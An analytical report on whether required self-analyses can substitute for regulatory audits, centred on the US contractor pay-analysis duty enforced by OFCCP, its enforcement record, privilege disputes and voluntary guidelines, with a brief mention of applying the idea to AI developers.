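# Can a required self-analysis replace an audit the regulator cannot carry out?

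## What is a required self-analysis, and what does an audit add?

A revised US regulation that took effect in December 2000 required federal contractors, the companies that sell goods and services to the government, to examine their own pay. A contractor had to review its compensation systems to "determine whether there are gender-, race-, or ethnicity-based disparities", in the wording of a Federal Register notice (2013). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Affirmative Action Programs* (2000), the requirement applied to contractors outside construction with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department agency that oversees contractors' employment practices, enforced it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the regulation in January 2025, and the Labor Department's rescission of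 it takes effect on 26 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *OFCCP Publishes Final Rule Rescinding Affirmative Action Regulations* (2026).

Suppose a contractor with 3,000 employees does the analysis and concludes that it has no disparity. Others would have difficulty knowing whether that is right, because the contractor holds the payroll, decided which employees to compare with which, and wrote the conclusion. The same difficulty arises wherever a government asks an organisation to report on itself. Examples include food safety, chemical plants and, more recently, companies that build advanced AI systems and offer a regulator a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

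### Self-analysis, certification, audit and re-performance

A required self-analysis is an analysis that a rule obliges an organisation to make of its own conduct, usually by a method the organisation chooses. A certification is only a signed statement that the organisation has met its duty, which the regulator receives instead of the analysis. Federal contractors have been subject to both. SHRM, the human-resources association, reported that they had to certify each year that they had an affirmative action programme, the document that included their pay analysis, at every establishment. An executive order of January 2025 introduced a certification that requires no analysis, in which contractors state that they run no diversity programme that breaks anti-discrimination law. The National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Continue to Be Haunted by the Ghost of EO 11246* (2026) points out that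 a false certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act, although the order never defines an illegal programme.

An audit is an examination by someone outside the organisation, who tests its claims against evidence and a standard. Practitioners use the word more loosely. Employers often call an internal pay review a "pay equity audit", and the contractor regulations required "periodic internal audits". This report treats both as self-analyses, however carefully the employer does them.

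Re-performance means repeating the analysis from the original data or system to see whether the result holds. For a pay analysis, an investigator would rerun the statistics from the payroll file, perhaps with different comparison groups. Many audits do much less than this. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked the safety plans of fish processors. An inspector came once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector only read the paperwork. Such a visit is still an audit because an outsider tested something, even though the inspector did not see the plan in operation.

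### Three jobs of an audit

An audit can produce information that nobody had before. For example, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) may take their own samples and measurements in a meat plant. Of an audit's jobs, a self-analysis can take over this one most easily, and can often do it better, because the organisation knows its own operations.

Checking information is different because it requires someone with no stake in the answer. A contractor can recheck its own arithmetic, but it cannot assure an outsider that it did not pick comparison groups that would make a gap disappear.

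Audits also deter false reporting, even by organisations that the auditor never visits, because the prospect of a check gives them a reason to report honestly. The strength of that reason depends on how often inspectors visit, how large the penalty is, and the detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection finds a fault that is there. If inspectors visit one firm in twenty, find one fault in five and impose a penalty of $1 million, a false report costs a firm $10,000 on average. If inspectors cannot recognise the fault, the detection probability is near zero and even daily visits would deter very little.

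Coglianese and Lazer see this problem as worst where self-analysis promises most. A firm gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors would be unlikely to spot, especially if it is expensive to fix. Yet regulators ask for self-analysis to learn about such hidden hazards. The firm's inside knowledge makes the analysis valuable but also makes concealment easy, so a regulator who gives up the audit keeps the benefit only if the firm wants to share what it knows.

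### Why a regulator might leave the method open

A required self-analysis lets the organisation choose its own method despite this risk. Coglianese and Lazer explain this choice by distinguishing rules according to the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or procedure, while a performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the means open. A management-based rule requires the organisation to plan by looking for hazards and deciding what to do about them, and often to keep records of having done so.

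For pay, a technology-based rule might prescribe one statistical model with a fixed list of variables, and a performance-based rule might set the largest unexplained gap that the government will tolerate. The contractors' duty was management-based because they had to look for disparities but could choose how. OFCCP used other words. Its *Government Contractors, Affirmative Action Requirements* (2000) described a move from "highly prescriptive standards" to a "performance based standard". Pay discrimination was also banned outright, so contractors were supposed to achieve a result as well as look for disparities.

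The first argument for rules of this kind is that managers know their staff, machines and habits in more detail than any visiting official will. Workplaces also differ, even within a small industry. When the FDA wrote safety rules for fruit juice, it found that no two processors used the same ingredients, technique and premises. A rule that names one technique also tends to keep firms using it after better ones appear, whereas firms free to choose can switch. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers may comply more willingly with rules they wrote themselves.

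They argue that the government should usually regulate the result if it can measure it cheaply, and that it can prescribe the technology if firms are much alike and their technology is stable. Management-based regulation is most justified where neither condition holds. This argument is sound, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to do without audits. Part of the reason to require a self-analysis is that the regulator has trouble measuring the result, and the same trouble stops it from confirming what the self-analysis found.

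How much this matters depends on what the organisation wants. In a small model by Coglianese and Lazer, *C* is the cost of doing the analysis, *M* is the firm's gain or loss from acting on what it finds, and *E(M)* is the gain it expects before doing the analysis.

- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* turns out to be positive, the firm will analyse and act with no law at all.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the government need only compel the analysis. Once the firm has the findings, it will act on them for its own benefit.
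- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* but *M* is negative, the firm will look unprompted and then sit on what it finds, so the government has to compel action.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the government has to compel both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the commonest case.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the facilities were reporting on themselves, and the figure includes those that carried out only a few of their projects.

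Requiring a firm to analyze itself can backfire when acting on the findings would cost it money. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that an analysis will uncover a saving of $1 million. The analysis is worth $100,000 to the firm, minus the cost of doing it. If there is also a 10% chance that the analysis will uncover something that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, before the cost of the analysis. The firm would then rather not do the analysis, and if the law requires it, the firm has a motive to do it poorly or hide what it finds.

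Pay seems closer to this end than to the Massachusetts one. A contractor that finds an unexplained pay gap may have to raise wages, perhaps with back pay, and has created evidence for anyone who sues. Some employers will still want to know about a gap, because finding it early costs less than a lawsuit later, but a regulator could not assume that all of them will.

In the model, what a regulator must be able to judge depends on the firm's incentives. If the firm will act on what it learns, evidence of effort may be enough, such as whether it hired trained people and whether they studied the causes of the problem. If the firm would lose by acting, evidence of effort proves little. The regulator then needs access to the underlying data, the technical skill to tell whether the firm's conclusions follow from them, and some way to check whether the firm did what it promised. Coglianese and Lazer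 expect firms to produce plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator cannot evaluate the analysis.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for fixed rules to be the main form of control. They would require developers to identify the possible harms of their own systems, test for them, document the results and keep monitoring after release. They also want regulators or other outsiders to audit firms, which may otherwise simply "go through the motions", and they note that nobody can audit an algorithm if its developer discloses nothing about how it was trained or how it runs.

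Coglianese's assessments of how much such rules achieve have varied. He and Crum point to lower toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. The two positions are compatible, because a planning duty can do some good on average and still give a regulator little information about any one firm.

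### Four reasons a regulator may be unable to test an analysis

Without the employer's own file, the regulator may have no data with which to rerun the analysis. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that no single federal source combines the demographic, occupational, working-time and employer information needed to evaluate pay disparities.

The regulator may have no legal right to see the analysis. In US law, privilege lets a client withhold communications with a lawyer and work prepared for litigation. Lynn Clements of Berkshire, a firm that advises contractors, told SHRM that employers should protect their pay audits this way. When a contractor objected on similar grounds in 2000, OFCCP replied that an enforcement agency must have access to pertinent records. But that exchange was about records of employees' sex, race and ethnicity, and a study that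 a lawyer has commissioned is harder to demand.

There may be no agreed method for the analysis. Pay comparisons depend on which employees are "similarly situated", and the regulation that OFCCP applied, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints in *Discriminatory compensation* (2023), describes this as "case-specific". Two competent analysts could group the employees on one payroll differently and reach opposite conclusions. The choice of technique was also open. Maly Consulting's *Compensation*, a page of advice for employers, lists several statistical tests and allows for non-statistical methods. In such a case the regulator can repeat the calculations and still have no ground for calling the contractor's answer wrong.

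Finally, the regulator may lack staff or equipment. The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer report that those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was good, because they lacked expertise in microbial contamination. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their area.

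A legislature can address some of these obstacles by ordering disclosure, narrowing a privilege or paying for more inspectors. Disagreement about method is harder to resolve, because somebody has to decide what the right comparison is, and a regulator that decides it for everyone gives up some of the flexibility it wanted when it left the method open.

### What "substitute" could mean

The claim that a self-analysis can substitute for an audit might mean that it replaces the audit altogether. The organisation reports, the regulator accepts the report, and no outsider examines the conduct. This is the most demanding form of the claim, since the self-analysis would have to serve as the check and the deterrent as well as the source of information. OFCCP's offer to accept contractors' own analyses came close to this but kept some oversight. As first proposed, the offer required contractors to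 keep records so that the agency could see whether they had really carried out a reasonable self-evaluation.

A more modest meaning is that the regulator uses the self-analysis to decide whom to audit. The report can then contain some errors, as long as it helps the regulator tell riskier organisations from safer ones. Coglianese and Lazer discuss a version with voluntary outside audits, where government inspectors should first visit the firms that decline one, because those firms are probably riskier. The sorting would become less reliable as firms learned which answers keep inspectors away, unless the regulator also visited some firms that looked safe.

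The self-analysis might also supply material for an audit that still happens. Food inspectors use a plant's self-analysis this way when they read its list of hazards, the limits it set for itself and its log of breaches, and then watch the production line. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe management-based regulation similarly, with organisations regulating themselves and government keeping the power to oversee how adequately they do it. The auditor saves time and has a written claim to test, but may look only where the organisation has pointed and so miss hazards the plan leaves out.

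## Could the US agency tell whether contractors had analysed their pay?

OFCCP could learn about a contractor's pay by running its own statistics on the payroll or by asking for the analysis the contractor was supposed to have done. It routinely ran its own statistics, but it did not routinely ask for the contractor's analysis until 2022. Within five months, it had agreed to accept proof that an analysis existed instead.

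### The duty and what it left open

President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin, and Johnson added sex to the list in 1967. The order also required "affirmative action", meaning active steps towards equal opportunity. According to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), each contract had to include an equal opportunity clause, and the Secretary of Labor could publish the names of contractors that broke it, cancel their contracts or bar them from new ones. By 2016 OFCCP oversaw about 200,000 establishments (individual factories, offices and shops), and its rules affected about a quarter of US workers, according to *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

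The duty to analyse pay comes from section 60-2.17(b)(3) of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which OFCCP published on 13 November 2000. It was part of a wider duty to "perform in-depth analyses" of the whole employment process every year. The next paragraph required contractors that found a problem to "develop and execute action-oriented programs" to correct it. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the government compelled both the analysis and the action.

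The rule did not say which employees to compare, whether to include bonuses, or how large a gap counted as a disparity. Before it took effect, the law firm Crowell & Moring called its new requirements "ambiguous" in *OFCCP Finalizes Rule Governing AAPs, Effective December 13, 2000* (2000).

OFCCP later confirmed several times that contractors could choose their own method. *OFCCP Now Demands Proof of Compliance*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm McGuireWoods, collects the statements. In 2006 the agency wrote that a contractor could use "any self-evaluation technique it deems appropriate" and did not have to use statistics. In 2013 it declined to mandate a method, and in 2016 it wrote that contractors had "substantial discretion". It recommended some form of regression, a statistical technique, in 2006, 2013 and 2018, but never required it.

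This freedom made the duty hard to enforce. In 2020 a Labor Department judge ruled on OFCCP's case against the software company Oracle, whose managers had reviewed their own staff's pay for general fairness and for consistency with company policy. McGuireWoods read the ruling as suggesting that such a review might have been enough, even if the managers never looked at race or sex. That reading is hard to reconcile with a regulation about disparities by race and sex. The judge was more cautious, finding "at least good-faith disputes about what compliance should look like" and noting that OFCCP's own statements supported Oracle's position. But if a company could believe in good faith that a fairness review satisfied the rule, OFCCP would have struggled to prove that almost any analysis was inadequate.

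### What OFCCP saw in a compliance evaluation

OFCCP checked contractors through compliance evaluations, usually of one establishment at a time. It drew up a list of establishments from government and commercial databases and sorted it by neutral factors, such as alphabetical order, number of employees or contract value. Each one usually got a courtesy warning and then a scheduling letter, which gave it 30 days to send its affirmative action programme and supporting data. By 2018 the data included each employee's pay.

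A compliance officer then carried out a "desk audit", an off-site review of what the contractor had sent. OFCCP's *Analysis of Contractor Compensation Practices During a Compliance Evaluation* (2018), a directive to the agency's staff, explains how officers were to handle the pay data. After checking that the submission was complete, they sorted employees into "pay analysis groups" of people in comparable jobs. They followed the contractor's own pay structure if it was reasonable and they could verify it. Within each group they used multiple regression, which estimates how pay varies with several factors at once. In simplified form, the equation for sex was:

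log(pay) = *a* + *b* × female + *c* × time in job + *d* × grade + other factors + error

Here "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If *b* was −0.04, women in the group earned about 4% less than men with the same grade, time in the job and so on. Officers ran separate equations for race and looked at base pay separately from total pay.

The factors included in a pay analysis could determine whether it revealed discrimination. If managers gave women lower performance ratings for the same work, controlling for those ratings would make the resulting pay gap appear explained. OFCCP therefore told its staff to test every factor for neutrality and leave out any tainted by discrimination. A contractor using its own method could skip that step.

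A pay gap in the desk audit was only a reason to look further. OFCCP called the desk audit "a screening procedure", in which officers might use an employee's age as a rough stand-in for experience. If the gap still seemed to matter, they asked for more information, interviewed managers and employees, or visited the site. About a quarter of evaluations in 2015 required a visit. Before finding a violation of this kind, OFCCP sent the contractor a notice and a chance to give an innocent explanation. According to GAO, 99% of violations between 2010 and 2015 ended in a conciliation agreement, in which the contractor promised to correct the violation.

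So OFCCP could audit a contractor's pay without relying on the contractor's own assessment. For the establishments it evaluated, it largely had the data that many regulators lack. But it was not repeating the contractor's analysis, because it used its own groups and factors and usually had not seen the contractor's. If its regression showed a gap, the contractor might have found the same gap and kept quiet, missed it by using a poor method, or never looked. A contractor might also have done no analysis even when the regression showed no gap.

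OFCCP could not re-perform a contractor's pay analysis, but from 2018 it attached to its notices the individual-level data that the contractor needed to replicate the agency's own groups and results.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO reviewed these evaluations from fiscal years 2010 through 2015. Each total below is the sum of GAO's counts of evaluations with and without violations.

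| Fiscal year | Evaluations | No violation | Discrimination finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4,445 | 83% | 2% |
| 2011 | 3,464 | 74% | 2% |
| 2012 | 3,496 | 67% | 3% |
| 2013 | 3,696 | 73% | 1% |
| 2014 | 3,471 | 86% | 1% |
| 2015 | 2,345 | 83% | 1% |

Over the whole period, about 78% of evaluations found no violation and about 2% found discrimination. The discrimination findings covered hiring and other practices as well as pay, so at most about 2% of evaluations found pay discrimination. Most of the other violations were technical, such as poor record keeping.

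According to GAO, OFCCP evaluated about 2% of establishments each year, or each establishment about once in 50 years on average. The true share may have been lower, since the 2,345 establishments evaluated were only 1.2% of the 200,000 that GAO mentions elsewhere. GAO presumably based its 2% on a narrower count of establishments. OFCCP had about 433 compliance officers in 2015, and its authorised staff fell by almost a fifth between 2011 and 2016.

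OFCCP did not choose establishments at random, so its results do not show that 78% of all contractors were obeying the rules. Those it did not choose might have been better or worse. They might have been worse, for example, if OFCCP tended to pick large contractors with well-staffed personnel departments. GAO concluded that OFCCP could not measure non-compliance among contractors generally and could not be confident that it was visiting the riskiest. OFCCP had tried to model risk, but it used data from past evaluations, for which establishments had not been chosen at random either. Constitutional limits on government searches partly explain the selection method, because they require an agency without specific evidence against a firm to choose by neutral criteria, though a lottery would presumably have met that requirement too.

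A clean result also depends on the inspector's skill. Every quarter, OFCCP rechecked a tenth of its closed cases for "major deficiencies", meaning errors that affected its ability to identify discrimination. It reported that the rate of these errors had fallen from 26% to 2% since fiscal year 2012. The figures are the agency's assessment of its own work, but if they are right, the later evaluations deserve far more trust than the early ones. Training was uneven, and one officer told GAO they had worked for eight months before receiving any formal instruction.

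The most telling figure on the self-analysis itself is that in 2015 close to 85% of evaluated establishments did not submit their affirmative action programme within 30 days of OFCCP's request. Contractors were supposed to write the programme within 120 days of starting the contract and update it every year, so most should have had it on file. GAO reasonably took the delays as a sign that OFCCP's procedures did not ensure that every contractor completed its programme, but lateness does not prove that a programme was missing. OFCCP granted some extensions, and a company might want its lawyers to read a document before sending it to the government. However, officials admitted to GAO that they could not verify whether contractors had written their programmes or kept them up to date.

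GAO recommended that OFCCP select contractors by risk and find a way to monitor the programmes regularly, perhaps by collecting them electronically or having contractors certify their annual updates. OFCCP chose certification and in February 2022 opened a website for it, the Contractor Portal. Existing contractors had until 30 June to certify. Starting with its evaluation list for fiscal year 2023, OFCCP selected contractors that had not certified. GAO then closed both recommendations as implemented, reasoning that contractors without a certified programme posed the greatest risk.

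That reasoning works for contractors that had no programme and, through honesty or disorganisation, did not certify one. It is much less useful for finding a contractor whose programme contained a careless pay analysis, because that contractor could certify truthfully. Once contractors knew that a missing certification could lead to an evaluation, they also had more reason to certify whatever programme they had.

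### The privilege dispute of 2022

During evaluations, contractors had often withheld their pay analyses from OFCCP. Many did the work through lawyers and claimed privilege, and OFCCP had not challenged those claims in court. Under guidelines in force from 2006 to 2013, it let contractors certify that they had done an analysis instead of producing it. DCI Consulting's *Understanding the Attorney-Client Relationship* reports that officers, particularly in the Pacific region, asked for proof of compliance, and that many contractors replied by confirming that they complied.

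In Directive 2022-01, issued on 15 March 2022, OFCCP said it would start asking contractors for a "complete copy" of their "pay equity audit", the directive's name for the required self-analysis. The copy had to show which employees the contractor had grouped together, what variables it had used and what disparities it had found. OFCCP might also ask how the contractor had used the results to correct those disparities. According to McGuireWoods, the agency would treat a refusal as an admission that the contractor had not met its duty.

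Whether a contractor could lawfully withhold its analysis depended on why it had done it. OFCCP argued that an analysis was not privileged if its primary purpose was to comply with the regulation, even if it also touched on legal questions. It relied on a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states. McGuireWoods answered with a 2014 decision of the appeals court in Washington, DC, in which the court asked only whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". If a company's lawyer ordered a study partly to satisfy the regulation and partly to find out whether employees could sue, it would probably be privileged under the Washington court's test but might not be under the western court's. Contractors could always take a final decision in an OFCCP case to the Washington court.

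OFCCP allowed a contractor to do one analysis for the agency and a separate, privileged one with its lawyer. If the contractor handed over an adequate analysis, OFCCP would generally not ask for the privileged one. Contractors still objected, because a document given to OFCCP would usually lose its privilege against everyone else. Employees suing over pay, or another government agency, could then use it too. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, set out its concerns in a letter of 5 May 2022. Seyfarth, another law firm, says that letter and other comments led to the talks that prompted OFCCP to revise the directive.

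The revision came on 18 August. OFCCP stated that it did not require privileged material and stopped calling the analysis a "pay equity audit". It also warned that a contractor could not simply invoke privilege and provide nothing. Proskauer's *OFCCP Revises Its Pay Equity Directive* (2022) quotes the three ways in which a contractor with a privileged analysis could now prove that it had complied:

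- provide a redacted copy of the analysis
- carry out a separate analysis that raised no privilege problem, and provide all of it
- provide a detailed affidavit, a sworn statement, that set out the required facts

The required facts were the date the contractor finished the analysis, the number of employees it included, the number and categories of employees it left out, the forms of pay it examined, confirmation that it had examined pay by gender, race and ethnicity, and the method it used. They did not include the findings, as Constangy's *OFCCP softens controversial Directive on "pay equity" audits* (2022) points out.

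The contractor with 3,000 employees might state in its affidavit that it finished a multiple regression in March, covering 2,900 employees and leaving out 100 interns, and that it compared base pay and bonuses by gender, race and ethnicity. This would meet the minimum whether the regression showed no gap or showed that women earned 8% less than comparable men.

Another part of the directive covered findings. If the analysis had identified disparities, the regulation required the contractor to correct them, and OFCCP could ask for evidence that it had. The evidence had to show how large the disparities were, which jobs and groups they affected, whether the contractor had investigated the causes and what it had changed. But only contractors that had found disparities had to provide this evidence, and OFCCP could not tell from the minimum facts which contractors those were. OFCCP's own regression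 could help, because a contractor that claimed to have found nothing would face awkward questions if the agency had found a gap in the same payroll.

OFCCP also listed details that contractors should supply to help it understand an analysis. These included the groupings, the reasons for them, the variables and the main statistical results, according to Morrison Foerster's *OFCCP’s Revised Directive Softens on Seeking Privileged Pay Analysis*. An analyst with all of these could have judged the quality of the work. But a contractor that relied on an affidavit had to provide only the minimum.

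### Does privilege help or hurt?

The argument for privilege is that employers will study their pay more thoroughly if they can keep the results confidential. Mondaq's *Compensation Analyses* advises employers to hire a lawyer before they begin, because almost any employer that studies its pay will find at least the appearance of discrimination and will not want to create evidence for a lawsuit. If OFCCP could demand every analysis, a cautious employer would choose a crude method, compare few employees and write little down. With privilege, it can use the most thorough method available, find the gaps and raise people's pay, which would benefit employees even if the regulator never saw the study. Coglianese and Lazer's model has a similar implication, since a firm that expects to suffer from what it finds has a motive to search badly.

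The argument against privilege is that OFCCP could not tell a thorough analysis from an empty one, and a contractor that knew this had less reason to do a good one. The two-analysis arrangement made this worse because a contractor could have its lawyer run the serious study in private and give OFCCP a simpler one that was less likely to show problems. This would not necessarily be dishonest, because the regulation allowed simple methods.

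Both arguments are plausible, but they concern different goals. Privilege may well lead some employers to correct more pay gaps, although secrecy makes that difficult to confirm. It cannot make the analysis useful as evidence to anyone outside the company. An employer that wants to rely on its study in public may also be unable to claim privilege. Constangy's *Company’s pay equity study is not privileged, court rules* describes a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had mentioned a pay study in its annual reports. The judge found that the company had prepared the study for a business purpose, so privilege did not cover it.

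OFCCP could still find pay gaps at the establishments it evaluated when contractors withheld their analyses as privileged, because it had the pay data. Losing the analyses mattered more for the other 98% of establishments, which it did not evaluate. If OFCCP had chosen establishments at random and seen their full analyses, it could have compared each analysis with its own regression. It might have learned, for example, that contractors' analyses missed half of the gaps its own staff found, which would have given it some idea of how far to trust the analyses it would never have time to check. It could not make this comparison without the contractors' findings, and GAO's criticism of how it selected establishments suggests that even with all the findings it would have learned little about contractors in general.

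### From analysis to certification

The pay duty lost its legal force when Executive Order 14173 revoked Executive Order 11246 in January 2025, because the regulation had no other source of authority. The regulation's text remains in place until the rescission takes effect in October 2026. In the final rule, OFCCP also argued that much of the old system was unlawful. Its constitutional argument mainly concerned the numerical goals for employing women and minorities, which it said pushed employers to take account of race and sex. National Nurses United, a union, objected that Congress had made the affirmative action duties statutory by referring to them in a law. The Labor Department replied that mentioning an agency's practice does not authorise it. Pay discrimination remains illegal under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, but OFCCP no longer requires contractors to look for it.

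Executive Order 14173 also introduced the certification about diversity programmes. A contractor that signs it falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The act provides for triple damages and lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, so contractors have far more to fear from it than from a conciliation agreement. However, without a definition of an illegal programme, the government may struggle to show that a certification was false, let alone that the contractor knew it.

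On 26 March 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which requires a further clause in federal contracts. The contractor promises not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in employment and some other activities connected with the contract, and agrees to provide the records needed to verify this. If it breaches the clause, the government can cancel the contract and bar it from new ones. But if a contractor has never analysed its pay, officials would have to do the analysis themselves from its records. The clause does not mention sex, so it gives them no new way to check whether a contractor underpays women.

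## What happened when the agency offered to accept contractors' analyses?

From June 2006 to February 2013, OFCCP offered not to carry out its own review of a contractor's pay if the contractor analysed that pay by a method the agency had described and opened the work to inspection. The terms are in OFCCP's *Voluntary Guidelines for Self-Evaluation of Compensation Practices for Compliance With Nondiscrimination Requirements* (2006).

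For several years after it created the pay duty, OFCCP gave no guidance on technique to contractors or its own staff. In November 2004, it published a first version of the guidelines for comment (OFCCP 2004). It received 26 comments, many of them from employers' associations and consultants, and relaxed several conditions.

### The terms of the exemption

In an ordinary evaluation at that time, OFCCP used its scheduling letter to ask for pay totals by grade, race and sex. A contractor that wanted the exemption instead replied that it "seeks compliance coordination", OFCCP's name for the arrangement. An official then telephoned to discuss the contractor's analysis and decided which documents to examine. If the analysis "reasonably" met the guidelines, OFCCP treated the contractor's pay practices as lawful under the executive order and did not investigate them further. A contractor whose analysis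 was only "marginally reasonable" still passed, but OFCCP could write to suggest changes. The contractor lost the exemption if it had not made them by its next evaluation.

To qualify, the contractor had to sort its employees into groups of people with similar work, responsibility, skills and qualifications. Sharing a pay grade was not enough. A group normally needed at least 30 employees, including at least five from each side of the comparison, such as five women and five men. Employees with unusual jobs might fit no group, and the contractor had to examine their pay another way, such as by reviewing the decisions behind it. If the statistics covered less than 70% of the employees at an establishment, OFCCP would look more closely at the whole analysis, but the contractor did not automatically fail.

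Every year the contractor had to test for pay gaps within these groups, after allowing for legitimate influences such as experience and performance. Establishments with 500 or more employees had to use multiple regression. The contractor had to investigate any gap of two or more "standard deviations", by which OFCCP meant at least twice the gap's standard error, the amount an estimate typically varies by chance. If there were no underlying difference, a gap that large would arise less than one time in 20. If the contractor could not explain the gap, it had to correct it. The first analysis could lead to back pay for up to two years, but later ones required the contractor to correct only current gaps.

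| Condition | 2004 proposal | 2006 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum group | 30 employees, 5 from each compared group | Same |
| Coverage below which OFCCP looked more closely | 80% of employees | 70% of employees |
| Multiple regression required | Contractors with 250 or more employees | Establishments or affirmative action programmes with 500 or more |
| Grounds for separating employees | Work, responsibility, skills and qualifications | Also department, full-time status, union coverage and similar factors |
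| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly |
| Gap that required investigation | Two standard deviations | Same |

In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Comments on OFCCP's Proposed Systemic Compensation Discrimination and Self Evaluation Guidelines* (2005), a committee of in-house lawyers asked OFCCP to raise the 250-employee threshold to 2,500. The lawyers said that filling in missing personnel data typically took hundreds of hours of interviews and manual record checks. They also argued that one analysis often stayed valid for at least three years. OFCCP kept the yearly requirement so that contractors would catch new pay gaps early.

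Some commenters suggested a cheaper, two-stage method, in which a contractor would run a regression only if a simpler test suggested a problem. OFCCP screened contractors this way itself, because it could not fully review the roughly 100,000 establishments it then counted. It admitted that its screening would miss some discrimination, but held that a contractor asking to avoid review should do the more rigorous analysis because the contractor stood to gain so much. This seems right, because an exempt contractor's own analysis may be the only one anyone does, whereas OFCCP has at least looked at the pay figures of a contractor that passes its screening.

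OFCCP could check the contractor's results. The contractor had to keep its data, its results, its reasons for forming the groups and a record of how it followed up any gaps, and make them available during an evaluation. With these records, officials could have rerun the contractor's regression. They could also check personnel files and interview employees. In effect, OFCCP offered to audit the contractor's pay analysis instead of its pay. Such an audit could uncover false data, arithmetic mistakes and indefensible groups.

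### Certification without the exemption

For contractors that claimed privilege over their analyses, OFCCP created the Alternative Compliance Certification. A company officer certified, under penalty of perjury, that the contractor had done a self-evaluation at counsel's direction and that counsel considered it privileged. OFCCP then did not ask for the method or results. It took no position on whether the privilege claim was valid, because it wanted to avoid long legal disputes.

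A contractor that certified lost the exemption, and OFCCP reviewed its pay as if the analysis did not exist. The law firm Morgan, Lewis & Bockius objected that the word "analyses" in the draft certificate implied a statistical study, and OFCCP removed the word, so an officer could certify truthfully after a very crude review.

The US Chamber of Commerce feared that the guidelines might weaken privilege in lawsuits by employees. If a company's study looked like the one OFCCP recommended, a court might infer that the company had done it for OFCCP and not to get legal advice. OFCCP called that inference unreasonable because its guidelines contained only general ideas, some of them taken from court decisions. But the Chamber's fear had some basis, since OFCCP itself argued in 2022 that an analysis done mainly to satisfy the regulation was not privileged. The Chamber also asked for a special privilege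 for self-criticism. OFCCP replied that it had no power to create one, although it accepted that many employers saw possible disclosure as a compelling reason not to do such studies.

### The proposal to review a random sample

The Association of Corporate Counsel thought it unfair to make contractors choose between privilege and a full review. It proposed letting a contractor certify its analysis, briefly summarise the method and the factors considered, and receive the exemption without disclosing the rest. OFCCP would then pick some of these contractors at random and review their pay.

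OFCCP refused. It expected many contractors to certify, because they would get the exemption without anyone directly examining their analyses. If many did, the random reviews would take up a "rather sizeable portion" of its investigators' time. OFCCP thought this would defeat the purpose of the guidelines, which was to reward contractors for doing an analysis that met its standards.

OFCCP was right that the proposal gave contractors little incentive to do a good analysis. A summary such as "multiple regression, controlling for grade and experience" is easy to write and reveals little about the quality of the analysis. A random review might find a pay gap, but a contractor that had honestly done a poor analysis would not have committed perjury, and the Association of Corporate Counsel proposed no other penalty. Many contractors might have accepted a small risk of review in exchange for the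 exemption.

The argument about cost is less convincing. OFCCP could have set the number of random reviews in advance and drawn them from the thousands of evaluations it already carried out each year. Estimating how often certifying contractors had unexplained gaps would have taken about the same sample size whether 2,000 or 20,000 of them had certified. Deterrence, however, depends on each contractor's chance of selection, and keeping that chance the same for ten times as many certifying contractors would take about ten times as many reviews. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to using random reviews as a deterrent than to using them to find out how far OFCCP could trust contractors' analyses.

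### How many contractors took the offer?

OFCCP proposed withdrawing the guidelines in *Interpretive Standards for Systemic Compensation Discrimination and Voluntary Guidelines for Self-Evaluation* (2011). The agency wrote that contractors had "rarely" used the recommended method, but gave no number. It added that in the few cases where they had, the arrangement had not been an efficient way to verify that their pay was free of discrimination.

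Employers' groups disputed this with a survey. According to DCI Consulting's *CCE Releases Survey Results From Leading Experts and Contractors*, the Center for Corporate Equality ran it shortly after OFCCP proposed the withdrawal, to gauge contractors' reactions. The Center received responses from 113 contractors and, in a separate survey, from 33 lawyers, consultants and other experts. It was not neutral, and cited the results in a joint comment that warned OFCCP against withdrawing its pay guidance without a replacement. Cohen (2011), in *CCE Submits Comments on Proposed Rescission of OFCCP Compensation Standards and Guidelines*, lists the other signatories as SHRM, the College and University Professional Association for Human Resources, the law firm Fortney & Scott, and Mercer ORC Networks.

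In the survey, 61.3% of the contractors used the guidelines, but fewer than 6%, or at most six contractors, used the exemption. The signatories suggested that OFCCP had confused use of the guidelines with use of the exemption, since it would not have seen a company using the guidelines privately.

The 61.3% is probably too high for contractors as a whole. People who used the guidelines had more reason to answer a survey about them, and about 41% of the respondents worked for employers with more than 20,000 staff, which can more easily afford statisticians. The exemption figure is more believable because it agrees with OFCCP's experience, even though the two sides were arguing for opposite conclusions. However, some respondents may not have faced an evaluation in those years, so they could not have claimed the exemption.

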